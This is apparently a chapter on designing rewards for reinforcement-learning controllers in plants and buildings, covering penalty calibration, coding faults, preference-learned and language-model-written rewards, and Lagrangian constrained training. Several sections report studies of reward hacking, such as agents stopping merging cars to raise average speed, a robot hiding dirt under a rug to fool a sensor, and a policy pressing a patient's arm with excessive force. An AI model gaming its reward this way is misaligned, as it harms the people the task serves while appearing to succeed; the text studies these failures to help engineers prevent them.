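### The risk that a penalty makes acceptable

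A reward can put outcomes in the right order and still permit far too much risk. The third check finds the *indifference point*, the probability of failure at which a gamble scores exactly as much as playing safe. It needs a safe outcome B, a successful gamble C and a failed gamble A. The designer solves

return(B) = p × return(C) + (1 − p) × return(A)

for p, the probability of success, and asks whether the people affected would accept a failure rate of 1 − p.

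Suppose a site has a spare generator. Keeping it running prevents blackouts, and switching it off saves 10 litres of fuel an hour. The designer sets the penalty for a blackout at 1,000 litres. Compared with an hour with the spare running, an hour with it off scores +10 if the power stays on and 10 − 1,000 = −990 if it fails. If p is the probability that the power stays on for the hour, the two choices score equally when 10p − 990(1 − p) = 0, which gives p = 0.99. The reward therefore favours switching the spare off whenever the power fails less than once in 100 hours on average, which could mean more than 80 blackouts a year, even though the penalty may have looked severe when the designer set it.

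The calculation also works backwards. If the operator will accept one blackout in ten years (87,600 hours), the penalty must be 87,600 × 10 = 876,000 litres.

Knox and colleagues also calculated how far a car would have to drive per collision before each of the nine driving rewards favoured driving over staying parked, and compared those distances with American crash statistics. All nine favoured driving even at a higher crash rate than the researchers' rough estimate for drunk 16–17-year-olds, including the only two that had ranked the parked car above the crash. The strictest reward still favoured driving at 2,000 times that estimated rate. One of the nine came from a racing game, where real-world standards do not apply.

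In buildings, the weight to choose is usually the one on comfort, and converting it into a price makes it much easier for a household to judge. Liebeskind, Bhend and colleagues (2026), in *Comfort as a Constraint or as a Cost in Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents to run the heat pump of a simulated 192 m² house in Brussels, using twelve weights from 0.02 to 2. In the units of their reward, a weight of w means that the agent should use up to 4w kWh to avoid one degree of discomfort for one hour. That is 0.08 kWh at the lowest weight and 8 kWh at the highest, or about €0.02 and €2.40 if electricity costs €0.30 per kWh.

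Knox and colleagues suggest going further and expressing every term in money, so that the terms can be added without weights. Some conversions already exist. In 2020 the US Department of Transportation valued a statistical life at $11.6 million when it assessed small changes in the risk of death. To put a price on a blackout, the operator would need an estimate of what customers would pay to avoid one.

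### Why a correct penalty can stall training

A penalty of 876,000 litres reflects the operator's preferences but is hard to learn from, because early in training the agent does not know when the spare is needed. Suppose its first attempts at switching the spare off cause a blackout once in 200 hours. With a penalty of 1,000 litres, the expected penalty is 5 litres an hour against a saving of 10, so the agent keeps practising and can learn which hours are safe. With a penalty of 876,000 litres, the expected penalty is 4,380 litres an hour, so the agent learns to leave the spare running all the time and gathers no more data on when it could switch it off. Knox and colleagues describe the same problem in autonomous driving, where an agent correctly learns that it drives too badly to attempt a trip and stays parked.

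The size of the number also makes training harder. Many algorithms train a network to predict the return, and an error of 0.01% of 876,000 is about 88 litres, nearly nine times the fuel saving that the network should detect. Blackouts also become rare as the policy improves. A policy that just meets the target has one blackout in ten years, so a simulator must run for decades of plant time to produce more than a few.

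Some designers respond by lowering the penalty until training works. This changes the task to suit the current policy, and the lower penalty remains after the policy has improved. Knox and colleagues propose starting with a reasonably good policy, or using a small penalty at first and raising it to its true value during training. The temporary reduction is then a form of reward shaping, and the final policy is trained with the true penalty. The engineer can also remove blackouts from the reward and set a separate limit on them.

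### Missing terms and faulty code

If a reward omits an outcome, the agent treats every level of that outcome as equally good. *PIRS* deliberately tests an extreme case, a reward that counts only the electricity used by five simulated houses and ignores comfort. Omissions are usually harder to see. The reward in *HetGPS* has a term for overloading the transformer, but its coefficient is zero in the main experiments, so a reader who saw only the formula might assume that the agent learns to avoid overloads.

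Redundant terms distort a reward by counting some outcomes more than once. Knox and colleagues give the example of a reward that penalizes both collisions and repair costs, so damage to the agent's own car counts twice while injuries to other people count once. They recommend moving the overlap into its own term, which is not always easy.

A reward can pass every check on paper and still be coded incorrectly. In *Silent Reward and Environment Defects in EV Charging Simulation Benchmarks*, Moumni, Alaoui and Kiouach (2026) report several such faults in their own simulator, which assigns electric cars to charging stations in Rabat and Tangier. None of the reward faults they traced caused an error message.

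The penalty for a car that could not get a charger should have applied once per car, but one fault made the program apply it again every second while the car waited. In one Rabat scenario, the simulator recorded an average of 9,402 rejections per episode for 75 cars, at least 125 times the correct number. On average, the fault inflated the count roughly 100-fold in Rabat and 10-fold in Tangier, so the same line of code imposed very different penalties in the two cities. The agents also learned from data that included the extra penalties.

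Another fault almost removed the reward's penalty for long detours. The program divided the distance by a constant to keep the penalty between 0 and 1, but it had already divided the distance in a similar way for the neural network's input. After the second division, the penalty at the end of each charging trip was at most one ten-thousandth of its intended size, while other terms had weights between 1.5 and 5.

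Moumni and colleagues studied a single project and did not measure how much either fault changed the agents' decisions. Still, both faults would have shown up if someone had worked out the reward for a few invented events by hand and compared it with the program's output. Their list of eight checks includes tests of this kind, which require no retraining. When they later rebuilt the benchmark, the list caught two new faults but did not cover three others.

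### Tuning a reward by trial and error

Designers often write a reward, train an agent on it, and adjust the weights when they dislike the result. Knox and colleagues asked about the design process behind the ten papers they mainly studied, and all eight teams that described it had worked this way. In 2023, *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, by Booth, Knox and colleagues, reported that 92% of 24 experts surveyed had done the same for their most recent reward.

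A designer risks tuning the reward to one algorithm and its settings, and then relying on it with others. Booth and colleagues tested how well rewards carry over in a small grid world where the agent must find food and water and can eat only when it is not thirsty. The agent's true score is the number of time steps without hunger. The researchers tried 5,196 rewards with different discount factors (γ) and ranked them by the true score that the agents achieved. On a scale where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation, the agreement between the rankings for γ = 0.99 and γ = 0.8 was 0.07. One reward produced a true score more than four times as high at γ = 0.8 as at γ = 0.99. For 107 rewards tested with four algorithms, agreement between pairs of algorithms ranged from −0.08 to 0.25.

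They then asked 30 people with training in reinforcement learning, most of them doctoral students, to design a reward for the same world. When the food and water were in opposite corners, 16 of the 30 rewards had an optimal policy that did not do the task. Twenty-two participants had tried several rewards and submitted one that worked at least in easy layouts. Of these, 15 had discarded a reward that did much better than their submitted one with at least one standard algorithm.

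The most common mistake was to score each situation by how good it seemed, without considering how the rewards would add up over an episode. One participant gave −1 for being hungry and thirsty, 0.3 for being hungry only, −0.35 for being thirsty only and 1 for neither. The best policy under this reward turned out to be standing at the water and drinking for all 200 steps, which collects up to 60 points without ever eating, even though the order of the scores looks reasonable. The equivalent mistake in a plant is to give a small bonus for a tolerable condition that the agent can maintain indefinitely.

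Trial and error is still normal in work on buildings. Liebeskind and colleagues cite a review of 79 studies that found 68 reward structures with weights chosen by trial. But their own experiment limits how far the grid-world results extend. They ran two learning algorithms and a model predictive controller with the same weighted objective, and the energy use of the three differed by at most 2% at the highest weight. The weight mattered far more than the choice of controller, mainly between 0.05 and 0.4. At high weights, each further degree-hour of comfort took about 100 times as much energy as at low weights.

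The two findings are compatible. Liebeskind and colleagues tuned the settings separately for every learning algorithm and every weight, with 128 trials each, whereas Booth and colleagues kept most settings fixed while they changed the reward. The results suggest that an engineer should choose the weight based on what it represents, such as the price of a degree-hour, and then tune the algorithm to that reward.

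Haghighat Damavandi and colleagues say that a balance between energy and comfort chosen for one building transfers poorly to others. *Building2Building* (2026), a benchmark of many simulated buildings, therefore divides each term by a constant that depends on the building type and on the results of a baseline policy, so that the same weight can be used for every building. This keeps the terms similar in size, but the number of kWh equivalent to one degree in the reward then varies between buildings and should be recalculated for each.

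Documentation matters because the effect of a reward weight depends on the other settings. Only one of the ten papers that Knox and colleagues examined in detail fully reported its reward, discount factor, step length and rule for ending episodes. In the generator example, leaving out the discount factor or step length could hide a penalty that is too weak. Suppose a blackout typically follows six hours after the agent switches off the spare. With five-minute steps and γ = 0.99, discounting over that delay reduces the penalty to about 49% of its original weight. The penalty of 876,000 litres, meant to allow one blackout in ten years, then allows one in about five years.

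### Better optimisation of a flawed reward

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) tested whether a small error in the reward leads to only a small loss in practice. They used nine deliberately flawed rewards in simulations of road traffic, an epidemic, insulin dosing and a video game. They varied the agents' capability, mainly by changing the size of their networks, and measured both the flawed reward and the true one.

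In five of the nine cases, agents ended up with a low true reward, and in four of those the decline came suddenly once the network passed a certain size. In one case, the agent controlled cars that were joining a motorway. The true aim was a short average journey time, but the reward measured average speed. Agents with small networks merged and slowed the other traffic slightly, while those with large networks kept their cars stopped on the slip road, which let the many cars already on the motorway keep their speed.

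Pan and colleagues sorted the flaws into three types. A reward can give the right terms the wrong weights, use the wrong measure for a concept (speed instead of journey time), or measure the right thing in too small an area. Wrong weights did harm in one of four cases, wrong measures did harm in three of four, and the one reward that covered too small an area also did harm. Nine cases are too few for a general rule, but they suggest that a designer should spend at least as much time on what each term measures as on its weight. In most cases the flawed and true rewards were strongly correlated, so a good correlation in early tests is weak evidence of safety. An operator who replaces a small network with a larger one, or lets the agent adjust a valve more finely, should repeat the checks even if the reward has not changed.

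More recent evidence supports this, though it comes from games and simulated robots. In *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems*, Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2025) ran automatic detectors over 15,247 training episodes in 15 environments. Reward hacking depended significantly on how often the agent received a reward and how closely the reward matched the true objective. Their countermeasures reduced reward hacking by up to 54.6% under controlled conditions but worked less well in practice. The counts depend on what the detectors classify as hacking.

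Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked whether any simplified reward is completely safe. They call two rewards *hackable* if there are two policies π and π′ such that

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

where J₁ and J₂ are the expected returns under the two rewards. In other words, switching from π to π′ improves one and worsens the other.

Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth one point to the owner. If the written reward counts only the attic and the bedroom, switching to a different set of rooms never raises the written reward while lowering the true total. If it counts only the attic, cleaning the attic alone earns a higher written reward than cleaning the bedroom and kitchen, although the owner would prefer the two clean rooms.

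The safe case is no longer safe once the robot may act at random. Under the two-room reward, cleaning the attic with probability one half earns 0.5 on average, while always cleaning the kitchen earns nothing. Under the owner's reward, the first policy still earns 0.5 but the second earns 1, so the two rewards rank these policies in opposite orders. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that, over the set of all random policies, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank every policy identically or one of them gives all policies the same return.

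This follows from the geometry of expected return, which is the sum, over all combinations of state and action, of the reward multiplied by how often the policy visits that combination. Each reward function therefore defines a direction in the space of visit frequencies. If two reward functions point in different directions, some small change of policy raises the return under one and lowers it under the other. With a finite list of policies, such a change may not be on the list, so a safe simplification of the reward can exist. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) restates the main theorem and corrects the result for finite lists, which needs an extra condition on the visit frequencies. It also proves a similar impossibility result for agents that exploit errors in a learned model of their environment, where the exception for finite lists no longer applies.

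The theorem establishes that a harmful change exists somewhere, but training may never find it, and the harm may be slight. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) calls the definition "particularly strict" and proves a narrower guarantee for its own method of correcting rewards. It shows only that the best policy under the corrected reward is no worse than a reference policy when both are evaluated under the true reward. For a plant, the natural reference is the existing controller, and operators mostly want to know whether the agent would be worse than that.

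### Constraints and a wrong reward

Singha (2026) argues in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* that an agent can satisfy every safety constraint and still exploit its reward. If so, an exact reward still matters even when constraints keep the agent within safe limits.

The theorem of Skalse and colleagues, as restated in *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable*, applies to any set of policies containing a region in which a policy can change slightly in every direction. If some policies stay strictly below a violation budget, the set of policies that respect the budget contains such a region. A reward that ranks those policies differently from the true objective is therefore still hackable, unless it gives them all the same return.

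In the generator example, suppose voltage and frequency must stay within limits at every step and the reward counts fuel, but the designer has forgotten that each start wears the engine by the equivalent of 15 litres. On a quiet day, the agent switches the spare off for ten separate hours. The written reward rises by the 100 litres of fuel saved, but the ten restarts cause wear equivalent to 150 litres, so the true result is a loss of 50. This happens with voltage and frequency within their limits throughout, since the constraints do not restrict engine wear.

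A constraint can stop reward hacking if it targets the exploit. Osei built a five-by-five grid in which a robot should carry four pieces of dirt to a bin but is rewarded for every cell that looks clean to a sensor. Covering dirt with a rug also makes a cell look clean. Trained on the sensor reward alone, the robot covered two pieces and delivered none. Osei then added a penalty for covering dirt and for holding undelivered dirt at the end. The retrained robot covered nothing and delivered two pieces, with the same sensor score as before, but it was still holding a third piece when the episode ended.

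The penalty does not explain the whole improvement. The second robot also trained for longer and learned partly from recorded examples of honest cleaning. In an earlier version, the program accidentally overwrote those examples, and the robot's true performance fell back towards the first robot's. Osei also tested only one layout.

Such a constraint requires a complete list of the ways to fool the sensor, and the grid in this experiment, with one robot, one bin and a rug, has only two. The number of pieces that disappear from the sensor's view so always equals the number delivered plus the number of penalised events. If the program blocked the agent after K penalised events, the number delivered could never fall more than K below the sensor's count in any episode.

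## Rewards derived from preferences or written by language models

Facility managers can usually say which of two days went better, even if they cannot put a price on a degree of discomfort. A program can calculate the weights of a reward from these comparisons. Engineers can also describe the task to a large language model, a program that generates text and code, and have it write the reward formula. They can also draw on records of how experienced operators ran a plant, which may reveal limits that nobody wrote down.

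### Learning weights from comparisons

The engineer first chooses the *features*, the quantities that the reward will count, such as energy use and discomfort. Each *trajectory*, the record of one episode, has a total for every feature, and its return R is the weighted sum of these totals. The weights are unknown. Researchers commonly assume that people's answers follow the *Bradley–Terry model*:

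P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(R_B − R_A))

Equal returns give a probability of 50%, and a lead of 3 points gives 95%, so mistakes are possible under the model and are most likely when two outcomes are nearly equal. Training adjusts the weights to minimise the sum of −log P over all the recorded answers, which makes those answers as probable as possible.

Suppose day A used 60 kWh and had 2 degree-hours of discomfort, while day B used 50 kWh and had 8. If both weights start at −0.1, the returns are −6.2 and −5.8, and the model gives a 40% chance that the manager prefers A. The manager does prefer A, so one small training step changes the weights to −0.040 per kWh and −0.136 per degree-hour, which raises the probability to 60%. A degree-hour now counts as much as 3.4 kWh in the reward, up from 1 kWh.

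If the manager never makes mistakes, each answer also sets a firm bound. Preferring A means that 6 degree-hours matter more than 10 kWh, so one degree-hour is worth at least 1.7 kWh. If the manager also prefers a day with 40 kWh and 9 degree-hours to one with 60 kWh and 4, a degree-hour is worth at most 4 kWh.

Comparisons give no information about features that the engineer left out, and they bound a weight only as tightly as the compared pairs allow. At the site with the spare generator, if a manager prefers a day with the spare on and no blackout to a day with the spare off that saves 240 litres of fuel but has one blackout, this shows only that avoiding a blackout is worth more than 240 litres. A penalty of 241 litres is consistent with that choice, yet it would justify switching the spare off even if that caused a blackout about once a day. A standard of one blackout in ten years requires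 a penalty of 876,000 litres, and to learn that figure, someone has to ask the manager about ten years of operation.

A learned reward may also depend on the agent that helped to produce it. In many methods, the agent trains while people compare examples of its behaviour, and researchers then judge the reward by how well that agent performs. *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (2023) points out that a second agent, trained from scratch on the finished reward, may fail even though the first succeeded. An operator who expects to retrain should therefore test the reward on a fresh agent.

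### Measuring agreement with a person's ranking

Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, propose a way to check any reward, learned or hand-written, before training. A person ranks some trajectories, the reward ranks the same ones by return, and the *Trajectory Alignment Coefficient* measures how well the two rankings agree:

coefficient = (P − Q) / √((P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y))

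P is the number of pairs that both rankings order the same way, and Q is the number they order in opposite ways. X counts pairs tied only under the reward, and Y counts pairs tied only in the person's ranking. The result ranges from 1 for identical rankings to −1 for opposite ones. Potential-based shaping does not change it, as long as the two trajectories in each pair start from the same distribution of states.

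In one example, a reward gives 10 points for a safe drive, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. A gamble with a 10% chance of crashing has an expected return of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4, so the reward ranks it above staying parked. Most people would rank staying parked higher. The two rankings agree on the other five of the six pairs, so the coefficient is (5 − 1)/6 = 0.67.

A reward that wrongly ranked staying parked above a safe drive, but got everything else right, would also score 0.67. Its error would only keep the car parked, which is less serious than allowing a one-in-ten risk of a crash, as the first reward does. The coefficient counts every disagreement equally, so an engineer has to check which pairs the reward misranks.

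Muslimani and colleagues tested the coefficient with 11 people experienced in reinforcement learning. The participants repeatedly chose between two rewards for the grid world with food and water in which Booth and colleagues had found many faulty rewards. They could always see an expert's ranking of 12 trajectories, with video clips. When they otherwise saw only the reward formulas, they picked the reward that trained better agents 65% of the time, though three of them made no mistakes. When they also saw the coefficient, they chose correctly 93% of the time, and with an added plot of the two rankings, 95%. Their rating of the mental workload fell from 3.2 to about 2 on a seven-point scale.

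The "expert" was the task's own scoring rule, which the researchers also used to judge the agents. The study shows that the coefficient helps practitioners when the ranking behind it is correct. Nobody tested inconsistent rankings, which a real facility manager may produce.

Later results are mixed. In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026), practitioners who tuned rewards with the coefficient produced more successful policies and reported 30% less workload, but they still went through 40 revisions. *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (2025), which trained agents for a racing game, found that the coefficient predicted which agents people would prefer only when the set of comparisons was large enough. The project's own runs collected at most 40 comparisons, which was probably too few. Coefficients also vary widely among rewards learned from feedback. *Reward Learning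 through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) compared five learning methods on three simulated control tasks and obtained coefficients from −0.01 to 0.88. One method scored 0.84 on one task and 0.16 on another.

### Comparing imagined trajectories

Collecting comparisons normally means running policies, including bad ones, which a plant operator would rather not do. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL without Environment Sampling* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill, 2026) presents EARS (Experience-Free Autonomous Reward Specification), a method that needs no runs.

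In its first stage, two copies of a language model hold a structured conversation, one as a stakeholder and the other as a facilitator. They receive a short task description and a list of the available measurements. They propose objectives that people might have, discard those that the measurements cannot capture, and write each remaining one as a short program that calculates a feature. They also estimate the range of each feature's total over an episode. For example, a feature between 0 and 1 at every step has a total between 0 and 192 over a 192-step episode.

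In the second stage, the program generates trajectories by drawing a random total for each feature from its range. It draws many pairs, each differing in at most two features, and presents the pair whose answer is least certain. In the heating example, the answers so far put the value of a degree-hour between 1.7 and 4 kWh. Comparing 10 kWh with 1 degree-hour would not narrow this range, since every weight in it gives the same answer, but comparing 10 kWh with 4 degree-hours would split it at 2.5. The program adds each answer to its data and recalculates the weights.

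Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues used three simulations from the study by Pan and colleagues: setting lockdown rules in a pandemic, dosing insulin and controlling cars on a highway. Each had two "true" rewards to recover. As a baseline, the researchers asked a language model to write the whole reward at once from a detailed description, which another model had written after reading the code of the true reward. For EARS, a language model with the same description answered the comparisons. The table shows the average Trajectory Alignment Coefficient over three runs.

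| Task | What the true reward counts | Reward written directly | Reward learned by EARS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pandemic | Critical cases, strict rules, changes of rules, and tightening the rules when infections are low | close to 0 | 0.32 |
| Pandemic | The same without the last item | 0.58 | 0.71 |
| Insulin | Death, blood-sugar risk and insulin dose | 0.21 | 0.84 |
| Insulin | Death, cost of insulin and cost of low blood sugar | 0.84 | 0.95 |
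| Highway | Speed near a target, safe distances and gentle acceleration | 0.17 | 0.20 |
| Highway | Average speed | 1.00 | 0.97 |

Prompting worked well for simple objectives and badly for the first objective in each task. On the first insulin objective, a model with no description of the goals scored 0.16, so the detailed description added almost nothing. The model that answered the comparisons had the same description, so missing information cannot explain the gap. Language models, like people, may be better at comparing outcomes than at assigning scores. The choice of features also matters. When the researchers skipped the first stage, used the raw measurements as features and took the answers from the true reward, the coefficients for insulin fell from 0.74 and 0.71 to 0.44 and 0.07.

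When given a less specific description, of the kind a careful stakeholder might write, EARS did worse than direct prompting on the first highway objective. The perfect score in the last row is also a reason for caution, because a method that exactly recovers a flawed objective also recovers its flaw. The objective in that row is average speed, the measure that led the larger agents in Pan and colleagues' study to stop cars on the slip road.

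No person answered the comparisons either. In a second set of tests, the researchers used the true reward to generate 1,000 or 2,000 answers per task. At half a minute each, 2,000 answers would take a manager about 17 hours, and some imagined trajectories describe situations that could never occur. To apply the true reward to imagined trajectories, the researchers fitted a substitute for it on the same 500 trajectories they later used for scoring, which may inflate these results. They also didn't train any agents on the learned rewards, so the coefficients show how well the rewards rank outcomes but not how an agent would behave.

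### Letting a language model revise its own reward

Most methods that use language models do train agents. The model reads a task description, and often the simulator's source code, and writes several reward functions as short programs. Software checks that each one runs, a training algorithm trains a policy on each reward, and an evaluator scores the policies. The software keeps the best reward and sends the model a report on the results, which the model uses to write new versions. Human designers also work by trial and error, and both they and an automated search can fit a reward too closely to one training algorithm.

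A language model's first drafts of a reward can differ greatly in quality. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) describes a run in which a language model wrote eight rewards for a simulated robot arm that had to press a button. All eight passed the software checks, but the policies trained on them ranged from one that never succeeded to one that succeeded in 89% of attempts.

A language model may also add unrequested terms to a reward. *Large Language Model-enhanced Reinforcement Learning for Low-Altitude Economy Networking* (2025) compares two rewards for limiting a drone's energy use. The hand-written one multiplies energy use by a penalty factor. The language model added a term for the drone's position, because good positions help save energy. This term may speed up learning, but it rewards a method as well as an outcome, which is the first fault covered by the checks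 for hand-written rewards.

*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* also introduces BIRD, a benchmark that runs competing versions of this loop under equal conditions. The researchers tested 30 design choices on nine simulated tasks, and only four clearly helped:

- keeping the version of each policy that earned the most under its own reward during training
- giving the language model a summary of the results
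- ranking rewards by how often their policies completed the task
- showing the language model the last four rounds of its conversation

Most other choices, including several of the researchers' own ideas, had small or inconclusive effects. Later rounds mainly adjusted the weights of existing terms. On ten robot-arm tasks, the policies improved, but the rewards did not move closer to the *reference reward* supplied by the benchmark's makers. An engineer therefore cannot assume that five rounds of revision have brought a reward closer to the operator's intentions.

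The most important result for safety is that a policy can score well and still be dangerous. In a simulated care task, a robot had to scratch a patient's itch. One policy earned a high reference reward but at one point pressed the patient's arm with more than 3 kilonewtons, roughly the weight of 300 kilograms. The reference reward included terms for contact force, but other terms in a weighted sum can outweigh them, whereas a hard limit on force would have ruled the policy out.

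The researchers also examined 67 learned policies for a simulated humanoid that had to walk or crawl. Nine earned more than 75% of the reference reward, and the two human raters judged all nine unnatural. Both raters were co-authors of the study, and across other tasks they agreed less about naturalness than about whether a policy had completed its task. However, the researchers wrote two policies by hand, one that hopped facing backwards and one that rocked in place, and these earned similar rewards. This is strong evidence that the reference reward is faulty, and it does not depend on the raters' judgments of naturalness.

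Behavior that looks unnatural can still be safe. An operator might at first have found the colder tower water chosen by Luo and colleagues' agent odd, although it saved energy. The force on the patient's arm is dangerous by any standard, but video does not show it. Human raters' judgments of whether a policy had completed its task matched the benchmark's scores well for the robot arm (a rank correlation of 0.78) but poorly for the care tasks (0.36). Some versions of the loop replace the human with a model that judges images. On high-scoring policies, the model's ratings differed from the benchmark's scores by about 0.42 on a scale from 0 to 1, nearly twice the human raters' error. In a cooling plant, an evaluator given only room temperatures and the energy bill would likewise miss a compressor that restarts every ten minutes.

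### Learning limits from demonstrations

*Inverse constrained reinforcement learning* infers the limits that experts respected without stating them, whereas the methods so far produce a reward (Liu, Xu and colleagues, *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, 2024). It starts from records of expert behaviour and a known reward. The usual model assumes that experts never choose a trajectory that breaks a limit, and that they choose each of the others with a probability proportional to exp(return).

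The program starts by guessing the limits, trains a policy to earn as much reward as possible within them, and compares this policy with the experts. If the policy often enters a high-reward situation that the experts avoided, the program makes that situation more likely to count as forbidden. It repeats the process until the policy behaves like the experts. *Confidence Aware Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes how a neural network can replace the yes-or-no limit with a number between 0 and 1, which training can adjust gradually.

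Suppose that switching the spare generator off for an hour earns 2 points more than leaving it on. The model predicts that operators with no rule against it would switch it off in 88% of hours. The chance that they would leave it on through all 20 stormy hours in the log is less than one in a billion billion, so if the log shows that they did, the program infers that switching off is forbidden in storms. If switching off instead earns 5 points less, operators with no rule would leave the spare on for all 20 hours with a probability of 87%, so the same log gives almost no evidence of a rule. The program can therefore infer a limit from the records only where breaking it would have earned more points.

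The deeper difficulty is *identifiability*, which means whether the data can single out one explanation. Operators may leave the spare on because a rule requires it or because they consider blackouts very expensive, and both produce the same log. *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes that many combinations of rewards and constraints can explain the same demonstrations. Researchers therefore usually assume that the reward is known and look for the smallest set of constraints that explains the data. This choice is permissive about safety, because the program leaves out any rule it doesn't need to explain the log.

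If the assumed reward is wrong, the program learns the wrong limits from operators' behaviour. Each start of the spare engine causes wear that costs as much as 15 litres of fuel, so sensible operators do not switch it off for a single hour to save 10 litres. If the assumed reward counts only fuel, the program wrongly infers that short stops are banned. When the price of fuel doubles, the same wear costs only as much as 7.5 litres, so short stops would save money, but the program still rules them out.

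Learning the reward from demonstrations does not solve the problem, even if the limits are assumed to be known. If warmer supply water saves energy and the limit is 45 °F, operators will run the plant at 45 °F whether they value the saving at €1 or €10. *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) proves a general version of this. Under a standard model of expert behaviour without constraints, demonstrations determine the reward up to potential-based shaping. When experts operate at a safety limit, other rewards fit the demonstrations equally well, and some may lead to different behaviour if the limit changes.

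The problem is worse with plant logs, because the "expert" they record is often an old controller with a fixed schedule. A program that learned limits from the hotel whose chillers followed preset temperatures might treat every other temperature as forbidden.

### How a safety engineer can use these methods

The safest use of these methods is to generate questions for people. An engineer can use a language model's list of features to spot a missing reward term, such as engine wear. The engineer can also ask the facility manager about a learned constraint: "You have never stopped the spare in a storm. Is that a rule?" If so, the engineer can write it as a hard limit on commands.

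Comparisons work well for weighing ordinary preferences, such as comfort against energy, where a small error does little harm. Setting weights for rare disasters requires questions about long periods or an explicit calculation of acceptable risk. An engineer can also keep a manager's ranking of a dozen varied trajectories and recalculate the coefficient whenever someone changes the reward. In the grid world, Muslimani and colleagues found that 12 well-chosen trajectories gave nearly the same results as 1,200, but a plant with many operating modes may need more.

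None of these methods shows that an agent will stay within its limits. A learned reward or constraint is an estimate, and an agent trained on it may exploit its errors. Most of the evidence comes from simulated robots, games, traffic and medicine, so an engineer has to check a generated reward in the cooling plant or warehouse before using it there. Before an automated search begins, the engineer should decide in which quantities harm could go unnoticed, such as compressor starts, line loads or contact forces. The engineer should then measure these separately and reject any policy that exceeds their limits, whatever its score.

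## Training a policy under a violation budget

Training has to find the policy with the highest expected return R among those whose expected constraint cost C is at most the violation budget d. Ordinary training algorithms maximise a single number, so they cannot handle a budget directly. The usual solution is to penalise the policy for exceeding the budget and let the algorithm adjust the size of the penalty as it learns.

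### The multiplier and its update

The algorithm combines the return and the budget in one formula, the *Lagrangian*:

L = R − λ(C − d)

The weight λ, which is never negative, is the *multiplier*. To see why the formula works, imagine an opponent who sees the policy and then picks λ to make L as small as possible. If the policy exceeds its budget, C − d is positive and the opponent can make L as low as they like by raising λ. If the policy stays within its budget, the opponent can do no better than λ = 0, which leaves L = R. The policy with the highest L against this opponent is therefore the one with the highest R within the budget.

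Training replaces the opponent with a gradual rule. In each round, the algorithm improves the policy for the reward r − λc, measures C on new episodes and then updates the multiplier:

λ ← max(0, λ + η(C − d))

where η (eta) is a step size. The penalty grows while the policy is over budget and shrinks while it is under.

The table applies this rule to the cautious policy (100 a day, no violations) and the aggressive one (130 a day, four violations), with η = 0.5, a budget of d = 1 and a starting value of λ = 7.3. The cautious policy always scores 100, so the algorithm picks the aggressive one only when 130 − 4λ exceeds 100.

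| Round | λ | Aggressive score | Policy chosen | Violations a day | Next λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.3 | 100.8 | Aggressive | 4 | 8.8 |
| 2 | 8.8 | 94.8 | Cautious | 0 | 8.3 |
| 3 | 8.3 | 96.8 | Cautious | 0 | 7.8 |
| 4 | 7.8 | 98.8 | Cautious | 0 | 7.3 |

After four rounds λ is back at 7.3 and the cycle repeats. Over a cycle, the policies average exactly one violation and earnings of 107.5 a day, the best result the budget allows. Neither policy achieves this alone, because the aggressive one breaks the budget and the cautious one leaves it unused. An engineer who stops training after round 1 and installs the latest policy gets four violations every day. A smaller η narrows the range of λ, but the algorithm still picks the aggressive policy in one round out of four. To get the average in operation, the operator would have to keep the policies from a whole cycle and draw one at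 random each day.

The starting value of λ also affects how long the algorithm runs the aggressive policy. If λ starts at 0, this lasts five rounds before the penalty reaches the break-even value of 7.5. If the engineer records earnings in cents instead of euros, the break-even penalty becomes 750 and the same rule needs 500 rounds to reach it.

### When a penalty can replace a budget

A penalty could in principle give a worse result than the budget it replaces, and the difference is called the *duality gap*. In the example, the highest L that any policy can reach for a given λ is the larger of 100 + λ and 130 − 3λ. Its minimum is 107.5, at λ = 7.5. The best random mixture of the two policies within the budget also earns 107.5, so the gap is zero. If the operator had to use the same policy every day, the best choice within the budget would earn 100, and the gap would be 7.5.

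For CMDPs in general, the gap is zero under three assumptions:

- rewards and costs are bounded
- at least one policy has an expected cost strictly below the budget
- the search covers all policies, including those that act at random.

The result depends mainly on the last assumption. Mixing two policies gives a return and a cost between theirs, so the achievable pairs of return and cost form a convex region. For such a region, there is always a penalty λ under which the best point within the budget scores at least as high as every other point. A neural network of fixed size can represent only some policies, so its region may not be convex, and there can be a gap.

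A zero gap also concerns only the best achievable value, not the policies produced during training. In *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020) cite proofs that training with a multiplier converges to the best policy within the budget. They add that the proofs require the multiplier to change more slowly than the policy, so the agent may break the limit in many rounds before the penalty takes full effect.

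### Damping the multiplier

Real neural networks change gradually instead of switching between two policies, but the cycle remains. Suppose the agent behaves aggressively on a share p of days. An aggressive day scores 30 − 4λ more than a cautious one, so let each round of training change p by 0.01 × (30 − 4λ). If p starts at 45% and λ at 7.5, violations swing between about 1.8 and 0.2 a day, with a period of 22 rounds, and never settle. The multiplier λ rises while the agent is over budget, so it peaks just as violations fall to the budget, and its high value then pushes them far below it.

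Engineers know this behaviour from badly tuned control loops. Stooke and colleagues point out that the ordinary update is integral control, because λ is the accumulated gap between cost and budget. They add the other two terms of a PID loop. With e = C − d, the multiplier becomes

λ = max(0, K_P·e + K_I·(sum of e over all rounds) + K_D·(change in e since the last round))

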